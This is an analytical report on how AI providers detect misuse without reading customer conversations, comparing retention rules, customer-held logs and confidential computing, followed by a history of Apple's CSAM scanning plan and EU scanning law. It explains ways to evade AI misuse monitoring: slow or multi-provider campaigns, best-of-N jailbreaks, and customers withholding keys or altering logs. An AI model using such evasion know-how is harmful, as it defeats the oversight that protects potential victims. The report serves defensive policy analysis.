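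Secure aggregation goes further by letting a server compute a total without seeing the individual numbers. Suppose one phone has a suspicion score of 3 and another has a score of 5. The phones share a random number, say 40, that is hidden from the server. The first adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. The server adds these to get the correct total, 8, but can't recover either score. With many phones, each pair shares its own random number, and these all cancel out in the total.

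In principle, this could give a provider the full benefit of pooling, since the 66% figure above depends only on the total. But the phones have to be in the right group first. In a total taken across a million conversations, 30 harmful ones raise it by only 0.015 standard deviations, too little to notice. An attacker who controls the device can also send a false score. Even if the total revealed a campaign, it wouldn't show which accounts to ban.

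Secure aggregation is more promising against scams, because the phones doing the counting belong to the victims, who have no reason to lie. Messages can also be grouped by the scammer's phone number or account name, so phones could contribute to a private count of how many people had received a suspicious message from the same sender. Unlike Singapore's ScamShield, such a count wouldn't depend on people recognising a scam and reporting it.

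Federated learning is a related method in which devices use their own data to improve a shared model and send back only the changes. Phone makers have used it, sometimes with secure aggregation, to improve keyboard suggestions. It could train a detector on every phone to recognise a new kind of scam without collecting the messages. But the detector would still examine single conversations, so it wouldn't reveal which accounts are working together. Federated learning and secure aggregation are still proposals for catching AI misuse across accounts, whereas providers already use grouped summaries and account signals.

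### Attackers who use several providers

Even complete records at one provider cover only part of a campaign that uses several providers. Anthropic acknowledges that in the 2025 espionage case it could see only the use of Claude. In a later romance-scam operation, Claude handled the conversations while other companies' models did other jobs. Attackers also change providers when one becomes difficult to use. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable 5, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

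Splitting a campaign between providers reduces the chance of detection, though less than splitting it between isolated devices. Suppose the 30 conversations in the earlier example are split equally between two providers that share nothing. If the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 1%, the chance that at least one provider catches the campaign is about 45%, compared with 66% if they pool their scores. The loss is greater with more providers or a smaller campaign.

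Providers already share some information. Anthropic says it gives other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities technical indicators, such as network addresses and website names, that another company can search for in its own records. The same actors appear in more than one place. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

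Members of the Frontier Model Forum formally agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Outside AI, a programme called Lantern lets online platforms exchange signals, such as usernames and email addresses, about accounts linked to child sexual exploitation. Each platform then investigates under its own rules, which helps prevent a false alarm at one company from getting an innocent person banned from all of them.

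Shared indicators work best when attackers reuse their accounts and equipment. Alibaba's operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines, all of which are easy to replace. Attackers also learn from published indicators what to change. A description of how a group behaves may stay useful for longer, but companies need a common vocabulary for it. Security teams often use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques with a standard code for each. Anthropic matched all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to the catalogue's categories. But the catalogue had no codes for what distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as having an AI agent run an entire intrusion and decide what to do next.

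Two providers could also compare lists of suspicious accounts using private set intersection, a technique that reveals only the entries both lists contain. It would work for identifiers that match exactly, such as payment card numbers, but not for linking two differently worded parts of the same task. That would require sharing the text or embeddings of it, and embeddings can also reveal much of what someone wrote.

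No form of sharing between providers would fully solve the problem Jones and colleagues described. If an attacker runs the weaker model on their own computer, the openly malicious part of the task never reaches a provider, so providers can compare only the innocent parts.

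## Can a provider monitor use without reading its customers' conversations?

To find misuse spread over many sessions, a provider needs some record of the earlier ones. The simplest record is the full text of every conversation, stored on the provider's own servers. This gives investigators the most information, but strangers may also read, steal or demand to see what customers wrote.

### What stored conversations expose

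Anthropic, for example, has fairly careful rules for storing conversations with its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, by default, none of the company's staff can read the stored prompts and answers. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

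These controls make it difficult to browse conversations casually. But misuse is rare, so many flags are false alarms, and some of the conversations that reviewers open and Anthropic keeps for longer will be innocent. A reviewer is far more likely to read the work of an honest biologist or security tester than a request for a cooking recipe.

Stored text can also leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats.

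Courts can override a provider's promise to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but it also had to produce 20 million chats for the lawsuit, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, but what people write in a chat can still identify them.

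Consumers have fewer ways to avoid this than businesses do. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's zero-data-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic also keeps conversations on its consumer plans. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI trains its models on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but not on business customers' data.

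A provider may still keep some customer data under a ZDR agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic's agreements covered its API and products that use a customer's API key, such as Claude Code, but not beta products or the Claude for Work chat service, unless the customer had negotiated otherwise. Files a customer uploaded for repeated use stayed on Anthropic's servers until the customer deleted them. Anthropic could also store text when it needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

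### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. Businesses that wanted Fable 5 or the closely related Mythos 5 had to let either Anthropic or the cloud company hosting the model store their text for 30 days. The launch notice, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, linked to a technical paper on the threats to the stored text and the controls protecting it.

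Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Its examples included espionage and extortion campaigns, and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works.

A provider can sometimes catch these attacks without storing text. A best-of-N attack often produces a series of flagged attempts, which the provider can count without keeping the prompts. Anthropic already kept its classifiers' results for ZDR customers. Stored text is more useful against a campaign whose parts each raise little suspicion, because software can group the parts by content. It also lets a reviewer check whether a flag was right and lets the provider search old conversations for a newly discovered kind of attack.

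An attacker can weaken the evidence by working slowly. In the earlier example of pooled scores, a provider that knew which 30 conversations belonged to a campaign would catch it 66% of the time. If the attacker spread those conversations evenly over 60 days, a 30-day window would contain about 15 of them, and the chance of catching the campaign would fall to about 35%. The provider could avoid much of this loss by keeping the scores longer than the text, which would reduce privacy less than keeping the text longer.

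Regulated companies objected to the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This claim is too broad, since the GDPR allows a supplier to store personal data for a limited time if it has a legal basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* makes the narrower claim that such storage is awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

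According to Anthropic's account of the complaints, a company that gives sensitive data to a new supplier has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Many companies must also follow rules on who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. These companies wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review any flagged conversations.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule.

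On August 19, about a week after Anthropic's report, OpenAI previewed a different approach. Its system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access and what security tools can detect in another. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may indicate a planned attack.

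OpenAI therefore agreed with Anthropic about the problem, but argued that customers shouldn't have to give up ZDR to solve it. The Next Web relays The Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI was also bidding for customers who disliked Anthropic's rule. It reports that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI promised to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

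On September 1, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which stores the logs in the customer's cloud account. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including an organisation whose members are the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. This meant that for at least the twelve weeks before the public beta opened on November 23, they could use the models without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic may have judged that established companies were unlikely to misuse the models deliberately, but someone using a company's stolen credentials still could have. The 30-day rule still applies to organisations with ZDR unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for the new arrangement.

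### From a conversation to an alert

Suppose an analyst at a bank uses an AI agent over three weeks to plan an intrusion into a supplier's network. Under either company's design, the agent's requests go to the model, and the provider's real-time checks can still block a dangerous request. The prompts and answers then move to storage that the bank controls. Pogorelec reports that with EFS, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after this transfer.

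The provider's software later analyses the stored conversations together. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the company's systems discard the text after analysing it and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. If the software finds a pattern in the analyst's requests, it creates an alert.

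*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests asking any AI service where it stores private data, how long it keeps it and how it uses it. For monitoring, it also matters who receives alerts and who can act on them.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic's servers or the cloud host's | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage in an option still in development |
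| Who holds the encryption keys | The provider, though eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read the text | The provider's software, and approved reviewers if it is flagged | The provider's software and the customer | The provider's software and the customer |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity |
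| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer |
| Who can restrict the account | Anthropic | The customer or Anthropic | The customer or OpenAI |

The table shows EFS with all its privacy options on. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that uses only one gets less protection. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the conversations stay within that company's systems.

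The bank can collect an EFS alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, from its storage or through an API and pass it to the system its security team already uses to track other incidents. The team then reads the conversations that the alert refers to and, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), reports its findings to Anthropic.

OpenAI can act sooner because it receives the type and severity of the suspected activity at the outset and can use them to decide whether to restrict the account. Its staff still can't read the conversation, so they may have to decide without knowing whether the software was right.

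CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia. In his view, the August dispute was about how much raw text to keep in addition to the signals derived from it. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and leave the case file with the customer. EFS moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

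### What moves to the customer

Gogia also observes that ZDR moves the work of investigation to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the same point to security managers, who now have to find people to check the alerts. Suppose a bank runs 100,000 AI sessions a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the false alarms alone would take 25 hours a day, about the work of three people. A large bank may already have that team, but a small software company probably doesn't.

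EFS also moves the risks of storing conversations to the customer. Under an ordinary ZDR agreement, a company could choose not to keep its conversations with a model. EFS requires a log, which a thief can steal from the customer or a court can order the customer to produce, though the customer can protect it in the same way as its other records. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, which presumably also affect how far back the monitoring can go.

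Employees may lose some privacy from their employer. A worker who asks Claude about a medical problem on a company account might rather have a reviewer at Anthropic read the conversation than a colleague in the security department. The employer often already has the right to inspect work accounts, but an alert gives it a reason to open particular conversations.

The providers lose a source of training data. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use EFS conversations to train its models or classifiers. If the software makes the same mistake at many banks, Anthropic can learn about it from the banks' reports but can't retrain on the examples unless a bank shares them.

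### A dishonest customer

Sending alerts to the customer works well if someone has stolen its credentials or an employee is misusing their access, because the customer wants to stop the misuse. But it works badly if the customer is the attacker. Under EFS, a front company set up to run cyberattacks would receive the alerts about its own activity, investigate them and report that everything was fine. The alerts would also show it which activities to disguise.

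Anthropic still has other evidence, such as payment details and the results of its real-time classifiers. It also approves customers for zero data retention (ZDR) in advance, which should exclude many front companies. But a criminal could buy or infiltrate an approved company, or get access to Claude through a legitimate company that resells it.

OpenAI's design handles dishonest customers better because OpenAI receives some information about each alert directly. A customer can't hide an alert simply by ignoring it or failing to report it. But OpenAI still needs the customer's cooperation to see what happened, and the customer can choose which conversations to share.

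A dishonest customer could also use its control of the storage and keys to evade monitoring. OpenAI already lets customers hold the keys to their workspaces, and its *EKM technical FAQ* says that nobody can access the data without those keys. If the new monitoring works the same way, a customer could withdraw the key and leave the software nothing to analyse. The provider would notice the monitoring had stopped and could suspend service, but the evidence might be gone. A customer with full control over the logs might also delete or alter selected conversations, which would be harder to notice.

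A provider could detect altered or missing transcripts by keeping a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each exchange. An altered transcript's hash wouldn't match the stored one, and if the customer left out an exchange, the provider would have a hash with no transcript. The provider couldn't reconstruct a long conversation from its hash. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions such a check.

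OpenAI's announcement, like Anthropic's, doesn't say whether the software compares the accounts of different customers. OpenAI could make a simple comparison by counting alerts. For example, if 30 unrelated companies triggered a high-severity hacking alert on the same night, it might suspect one attacker with 30 stolen keys. It couldn't use those alerts to connect differently worded parts of a task, because a category and a severity level give too little information about each part. With EFS, comparing accounts would be even harder when the cloud companies run the safeguards, because the evidence is divided among Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

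### Hiding the text from the provider's own machines

*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes both companies' new designs as a move from promising not to look at customers' data to being unable to see it. That is not yet true of all their systems. Customer-held keys protect a stored log, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the text to answer a prompt or search for misuse, and someone with full control of that server could copy the text from its memory.

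Confidential computing is meant to keep a machine's operating system and administrators from reading a protected program's data. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Prompts are encrypted in memory but readable inside the chip while it works on them, so Faisal's description of prompts as staying encrypted while OpenAI's model processes them is imprecise.

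Attestation by the server lets the customer check that the right program is in the protected memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares the hardware to a vault built into the main processor and the graphics chip. This hardware can also protect the AI model from the hardware's owner, so a developer can run a valuable model in another company's data centre with less risk of theft.

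Apple was the first large company to offer this kind of protection widely to consumers. It introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone gets signed statements from a group of servers about the software they are running. It checks that the software appears in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address from Apple. The server produces the answer and erases the data. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it, and gives its own engineers no way to look inside a server remotely.

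*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for private inference on widely available hardware, treats Apple's design as the state of the art. It finds Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, difficult to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program. Google introduced the service in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Google had the security company NCC Group review the system, which is useful, but outsiders can inspect much less of it than of Apple's system.

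OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It introduced Private Inference, which runs its models in attested hardware, at its developer conference on September 29, 2026. On November 25, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of customers. The service is still in alpha and has no published price, and according to Faisal it needs more confidential-computing capacity before a wide release. It is intended for businesses at first, but OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Private Computing* also mentions private inference for ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

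### What a sealed detector may report

A detector can run inside the protected environment, where it can read the conversation and, if it runs alongside the model, the model's activations. The protection therefore doesn't make detection less accurate, and the difficult part is deciding what information may leave the environment.

| What leaves the environment | What the provider can do | What the provider learns about the user |
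|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Have the detector block the answer | Nothing |
| Daily totals over many users | See whether attacks are increasing | Almost nothing about any one person |
| An account, a category and a severity | Warn or suspend the account, or compare it with others | That the account probably did something of that kind |
| The flagged text | Investigate fully | Everything in the flagged conversation |

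Blocking without reporting gives the user the most privacy, but it lets an attacker try repeatedly without the provider noticing. The detector could count flags itself and refuse further requests after several, but it would need memory that lasts between sessions and a reliable way to recognise the same account.

Apple's design makes this kind of monitoring difficult because it hides who sent a request as well as what it contained. That is reasonable for a service that mainly summarises messages and rewrites text. A provider selling a model that can carry out cyberattacks has more reason to know which customer sent a dangerous request, even if nobody can read the request itself.

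An alert with an account, a category and a severity level may be a good compromise, but that depends more on the list of categories than on the length of the alert. With ten categories and three levels, the alert can take only 30 forms for each account, so it reveals very little of the text. Even so, the category alone can reveal too much about a customer if it is "criticism of the government".

Stored logs create a further problem, because a provider that can choose new detectors can keep running them on the same conversation. Twenty independent yes-or-no results can distinguish about a million possibilities. A provider could limit this by fixing the list of detectors, publishing it and configuring the protected hardware to run only those detectors. The customer's device could then check through attestation that the list hadn't changed.

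*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse-monitoring systems among the things that users of these clouds must still trust, along with the hardware's maker and the companies that run the network. It therefore describes private AI clouds as weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in the conversation have the keys.

### Trust in the hardware

Attestation depends on secret keys inside the chip, and researchers have extracted some of them. In October 2025, an academic team demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 placed between a server's processor and its memory. The team recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, and used keys from an Intel machine to forge attestations. A customer's device would accept such a forgery as proof that it was talking to a protected server when it wasn't.

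This attack needs physical access to the server. A remote intruder wouldn't have it, but the company that runs the data centre does, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from that company too. Chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will resist such attacks. Apple tries to reduce the danger by inspecting servers before installing them and by preventing anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a server they have tampered with.

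Confidential computing is still useful to a customer who mainly worries about curious employees, ordinary hackers or a court order for old chats. An employee with a password can't read the protected memory, and a provider can't hand over text it never had in readable form. A court might order the provider to change its software and start recording, but if the system works like Apple's, the change would have to appear in the public log before anyone's phone accepted it.

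### Appeals, updates and child abuse images

Automated review keeps strangers from reading customers' conversations, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If OpenAI restricts a pharmaceutical company's account because of a false alarm about biological weapons, nobody at OpenAI can check the research that triggered it. The company can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations, but it may then face the choice ZDR was meant to prevent, between revealing a trade secret and losing access to a tool its scientists use every day.

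An independent reviewer could make appeals less intrusive. The customer could show the flagged conversation to a cleared lawyer or auditor, who would tell OpenAI only whether the alert was justified. A customer in a regulated industry might already have such a reviewer, though OpenAI would need a reason to trust someone the customer pays.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the difficulties with these systems. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds them, argues that they can strengthen both safety and privacy because hardware can enforce limits that would otherwise depend on company policy.

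Updating a detector quickly can conflict with reviewing it carefully. Suppose attackers discover a jailbreak on Friday evening. The safety team wants to replace the detector that night, but a customer wants someone to examine the new version before it reads confidential files. One option is to let the provider release an emergency version immediately, as long as it publishes the change and gets a review before adding new categories of alert. Failures are also harder to diagnose, because engineers can't look at the conversation that caused a crash or got past the detector.

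Child abuse images, which US law requires providers to report, are an exception to the rule that no employee sees the content. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even for ZDR customers. A reviewer has to see the image to tell whether the software was right, so a category and a severity level aren't enough.

A sealed system that scans for these images would therefore need a way to release some content. The hardware could limit releases to images that a particular detector had flagged, and the customer could verify that limit through attestation. But a later version of the software could use the same route to release other material. A public record of software versions would help outsiders notice the change.

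### What it costs

A billion tokens a day is roughly four gigabytes of text, so a month of logs takes up about 120 gigabytes and costs around $3 a month to store at typical cloud prices. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storage and for each time the software reads the logs or moves them elsewhere. If Anthropic's software copied the whole month's logs out of the customer's cloud every day, the transfer could cost about $300 a month, which is still much less than the salary of one person checking alerts.

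Confidential computing doesn't add much work to each request either. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells confidential-computing services, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. Large providers also have to set up enough suitable machines, publish and review software, and fix faults that engineers can't observe directly.

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for a large AI model. In 2024, a research system called THOR took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model of roughly 110 million parameters. The same chip could do the unencrypted work in a few milliseconds, around 100,000 times faster. Even if the method were a thousand times faster than THOR, each request would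 take about a hundred times as much computing time as an unencrypted one.

A detector that runs on encrypted text is slow, and its verdict is also encrypted, so only the holder of the key can read it. If the user holds the key, the provider has to ask the user whether the detector found anything. That might suit someone who wants a warning about a scam, but a user planning an attack could lie.

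## What did the dispute over client-side scanning establish?

Years before AI companies did, messaging companies faced the problem of checking content they can't read. On an end-to-end encrypted service, any search for illegal content has to run on a user's phone. The longest argument about whether to allow such searches concerns images of child sexual abuse, and Apple produced the most detailed design.

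### Apple's plan, step by step

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service, for copies of images that child-protection organisations had already identified as abuse.

The phone would first compute a perceptual hash of each photo. Unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes, a perceptual hash usually stays the same when someone resizes or compresses the photo. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to reduce each photo to a 96-bit code.

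The next step was to compare this code with the codes of known abuse images. The phone did part of this work and Apple's servers did the rest, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*. Apple encrypted the list of known codes before putting it on phones, so phone owners couldn't read it. Private set intersection would give the server no information about photos that didn't match, and the phone couldn't detect which ones did.

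With each photo, the phone would upload an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the hash and a small copy of the picture. Each matching voucher would give Apple one piece of a key, and Apple would need a threshold number of pieces to assemble the key and open any of the copies. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that Apple expected to set the threshold at 30. The phone would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't tell how many real matches an account had until the account passed the threshold.

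At 30 matches, Apple could decrypt the small copies of the matching photos but not of any others. Its servers would then check these copies with a second, independent hash. Apple, quoted in the blog Educated Guesswork, said this was to reject innocent images that someone had altered to cause false matches. Finally, an Apple employee would look at the pictures. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the US clearing house.

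*Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) reports Apple's estimate that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was one in a trillion. In Apple's tests, three of 100 million ordinary photos matched by mistake. At that rate, about one in 330 libraries of 100,000 photos would contain a false match, so reporting people after one match would have accused many innocent customers. Thirty accidental matches in one library are so unlikely that Apple's estimate is believable, if the errors are independent and nobody causes them deliberately.

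According to *crypto in context*, few people questioned the proofs that the encryption would work as Apple described. The objections were about who would control the list and what else the phone might search for.

### Why Apple dropped it

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after protests from security researchers and civil liberties groups, and cancelled it in December 2022. It said it had consulted experts and that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. On the same day, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for most of iCloud, including photos.

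Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, in a letter to Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group. It wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It also warned that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of encrypted messages. Two years earlier, Apple had argued that its design would prevent this kind of expansion.

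Many child-protection groups thought Apple had abandoned a tool that would have helped victims. In 2023, Apple sent 267 reports of suspected abuse material to the US clearing house, while Meta sent about 30 million. These counts include duplicates, and Meta runs much larger social networks, but the gap is so wide that it must also reflect Apple searching less for such material. In December 2024, a woman whose abuse images were still circulating sued Apple for dropping the plan.

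### Could a narrow search stay narrow?

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case against client-side scanning. It was published two months after Apple's announcement, and its 14 authors include Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. One of its main concerns is that the phone's owner can't see which images the phone is scanning for. There are good reasons to hide a list of abuse images, but the matching software works equally well on any picture, and the owner can't tell whether the list also contains a protest poster or a leaked document.

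Princeton researchers Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer had already built a similar system and reached the same conclusion. They warned that a service could swap in a different list without its users ever knowing.

Apple offered several safeguards. It would use only images that appeared on the lists of at least two organisations under different governments. It would publish a code computed from the encrypted list, so people could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. It promised to refuse any government's request to add other material.

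Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. Both were senior technical officials in British intelligence, though they present the paper as separate from government policy. In their view, critics had found flaws in particular designs, which engineers could fix. For example, several child-protection organisations could control the list together, and flagged images could go to those organisations without the platform seeing them.

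These safeguards would make secret changes much harder, because a government would need to influence organisations in two countries or get Apple's help. The safeguards would do less against a government that acted openly. Once every phone had the software, a new law could require Apple to search for something else. Apple could no longer reply that it had no means of doing so, and its promise to refuse would last only as long as refusing was legal.

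Checking the list may not be enough either. In 2023, Shubham Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London trained a perceptual hash to perform a second, hidden task. It matched an ordinary hash at finding copies of known images, but it also recognised one chosen person's face 67% of the time. Adding a single picture to the list activated the face recognition, and that picture could look like the illegal images around it. An inspector could therefore approve every entry without noticing the added function. This was a laboratory demonstration, and there is no sign that Apple planned anything similar, but it undermines the assurance that a system with a vetted list can find only what is on the list.

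Even if the list contains only what it should, critics object that the phone searches everyone. Police usually need some reason to suspect a person before they search a home or tap a phone, but client-side scanning requires no suspicion. Abelson and colleagues consider it bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. Supporters reply that for almost everyone, nothing readable leaves the phone and no person looks at anything. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that identifies and lists abuse images, has called the matching technology effective and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

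European law supports one of the critics' points. The preamble to the EU's current rules on voluntary scanning describes the practice as an interference with the privacy of all users, even when the aim is legitimate. Scanning therefore needs a justification, which governments can still try to give by pointing to the harm it prevents.

The scanner would also be new software with access to private pictures on hundreds of millions of phones. Abelson and colleagues argue that this creates security risks for people who have done nothing wrong. A criminal might exploit a flaw in the scanner, or fill someone's photo library with altered images to trigger false matches. Apple's second hash and its human reviewers were a reasonable safeguard against false matches, but they wouldn't have protected a phone from an attack on the scanner.

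### How much would it catch?

Perceptual hashing works well on copies that have been resized or saved again, but badly against someone trying to avoid it. In 2022, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye found that they could alter more than 99.9% of images enough to prevent a match while keeping them much the same to a person. Loosening the match enough to make this harder would probably have flagged more than a billion images a day. Lukas Struppek and colleagues tested a version of NeuralHash that a researcher had extracted from Apple's software, and found that slight changes could hide a listed image or make an innocent one match. Apple said that the extracted version wasn't the one it planned to use.

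A determined offender could therefore evade detection, but many offenders don't try. According to the European Commission's *la comision celebra el acuerdo politico sobre las normas de derecho penal*, up to 80% of child abuse investigations begin with a report from an online service. The reports it cites contained 61.8 million files. Most such reports come from large services that openly say they scan, so even a detector that is easy to evade can catch many people.

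Germany's federal police found that nearly half of the roughly 206,000 reports they received in 2024 didn't describe a crime under German law. These figures come almost entirely from scanning on companies' servers. Apple never launched its system, so nobody knows how many offenders would have kept using a phone that searched their photos, or whether governments would have demanded that it search for more.

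Critics also question whether child protection should centre on software. Ross Anderson, who co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, replied to Levy and Robinson in October 2022. He welcomed their attention to detail but argued that AI can't replace local police, social workers and teachers, and that detecting grooming from text is much less reliable than Levy and Robinson hoped. The IWF and similar groups would answer that finding the images is what allows police to reach many victims.

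### What the European Union has decided so far

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 that protection has covered messaging apps and web-based email. A company that wants to scan messages for abuse material therefore needs an exemption, which the EU first granted in 2021 as a temporary measure.

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that went much further. It would have let authorities order a service to search its users' messages, including encrypted ones. Rudl (2026) notes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that this would have meant client-side scanning. Critics called the proposal "Chat Control".

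The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages in November 2023. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, took two years longer to agree on a position. Euronews (2025) lists failed attempts at a compromise by the Czech, Spanish, Belgian, Hungarian and Polish presidencies. Denmark then tried to revive mandatory scanning, but opposition from Germany and other countries made agreement impossible, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. In November 2025, the Council agreed to let companies scan voluntarily, and left out encrypted messages.

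Some critics question how voluntary the scanning would be. An article quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) argues that the Council's text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scan, making scanning a business expectation.

| | Whose messages | What to look for | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's 2022 proposal | All users of a service that receives an order | Known images, new images and grooming | Included |
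| Council, November 2025 | All users, if the company chooses | Known images, new images and grooming | Excluded |
| Parliament, November 2026 | Specific suspects, with a judge's approval | Known material | Excluded |
| Temporary exemption, July 2026 | All users, if the company chooses | Known images, new images and grooming | Excluded |

The Commission wanted to extend the temporary exemption to April 2028. CADE's *EDPS issues opinion on proposal to extend interim EU rules* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor accepted the aim but repeated earlier concerns about the legal basis. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members voted 311 to 228 against the extension on March 26, 2026, and the exemption expired after April 3. In Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules*, the IWF's head, Kerry Smith, calls the vote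 "a devastating failure" and warns that every day without detection means more victims.

The Council then sent the exemption back for a second vote. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), 314 members voted to reject it on July 9 and 276 voted to keep it. Rejection at that stage needed 360 votes, so the exemption survived, but Parliament added a clause excluding encrypted messages. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) shows that every country except Hungary voted for the amended text two weeks later. The exemption is valid until April 3, 2028.

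The exemption in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) doesn't cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This wording appears to exclude client-side scanning on both the sender's phone, where the scanner reads a message that the app is about to encrypt, and the recipient's phone, where it reads a message that the app has just decrypted. If so, a messaging company that scanned encrypted chats on its users' phones couldn't rely on the exemption.

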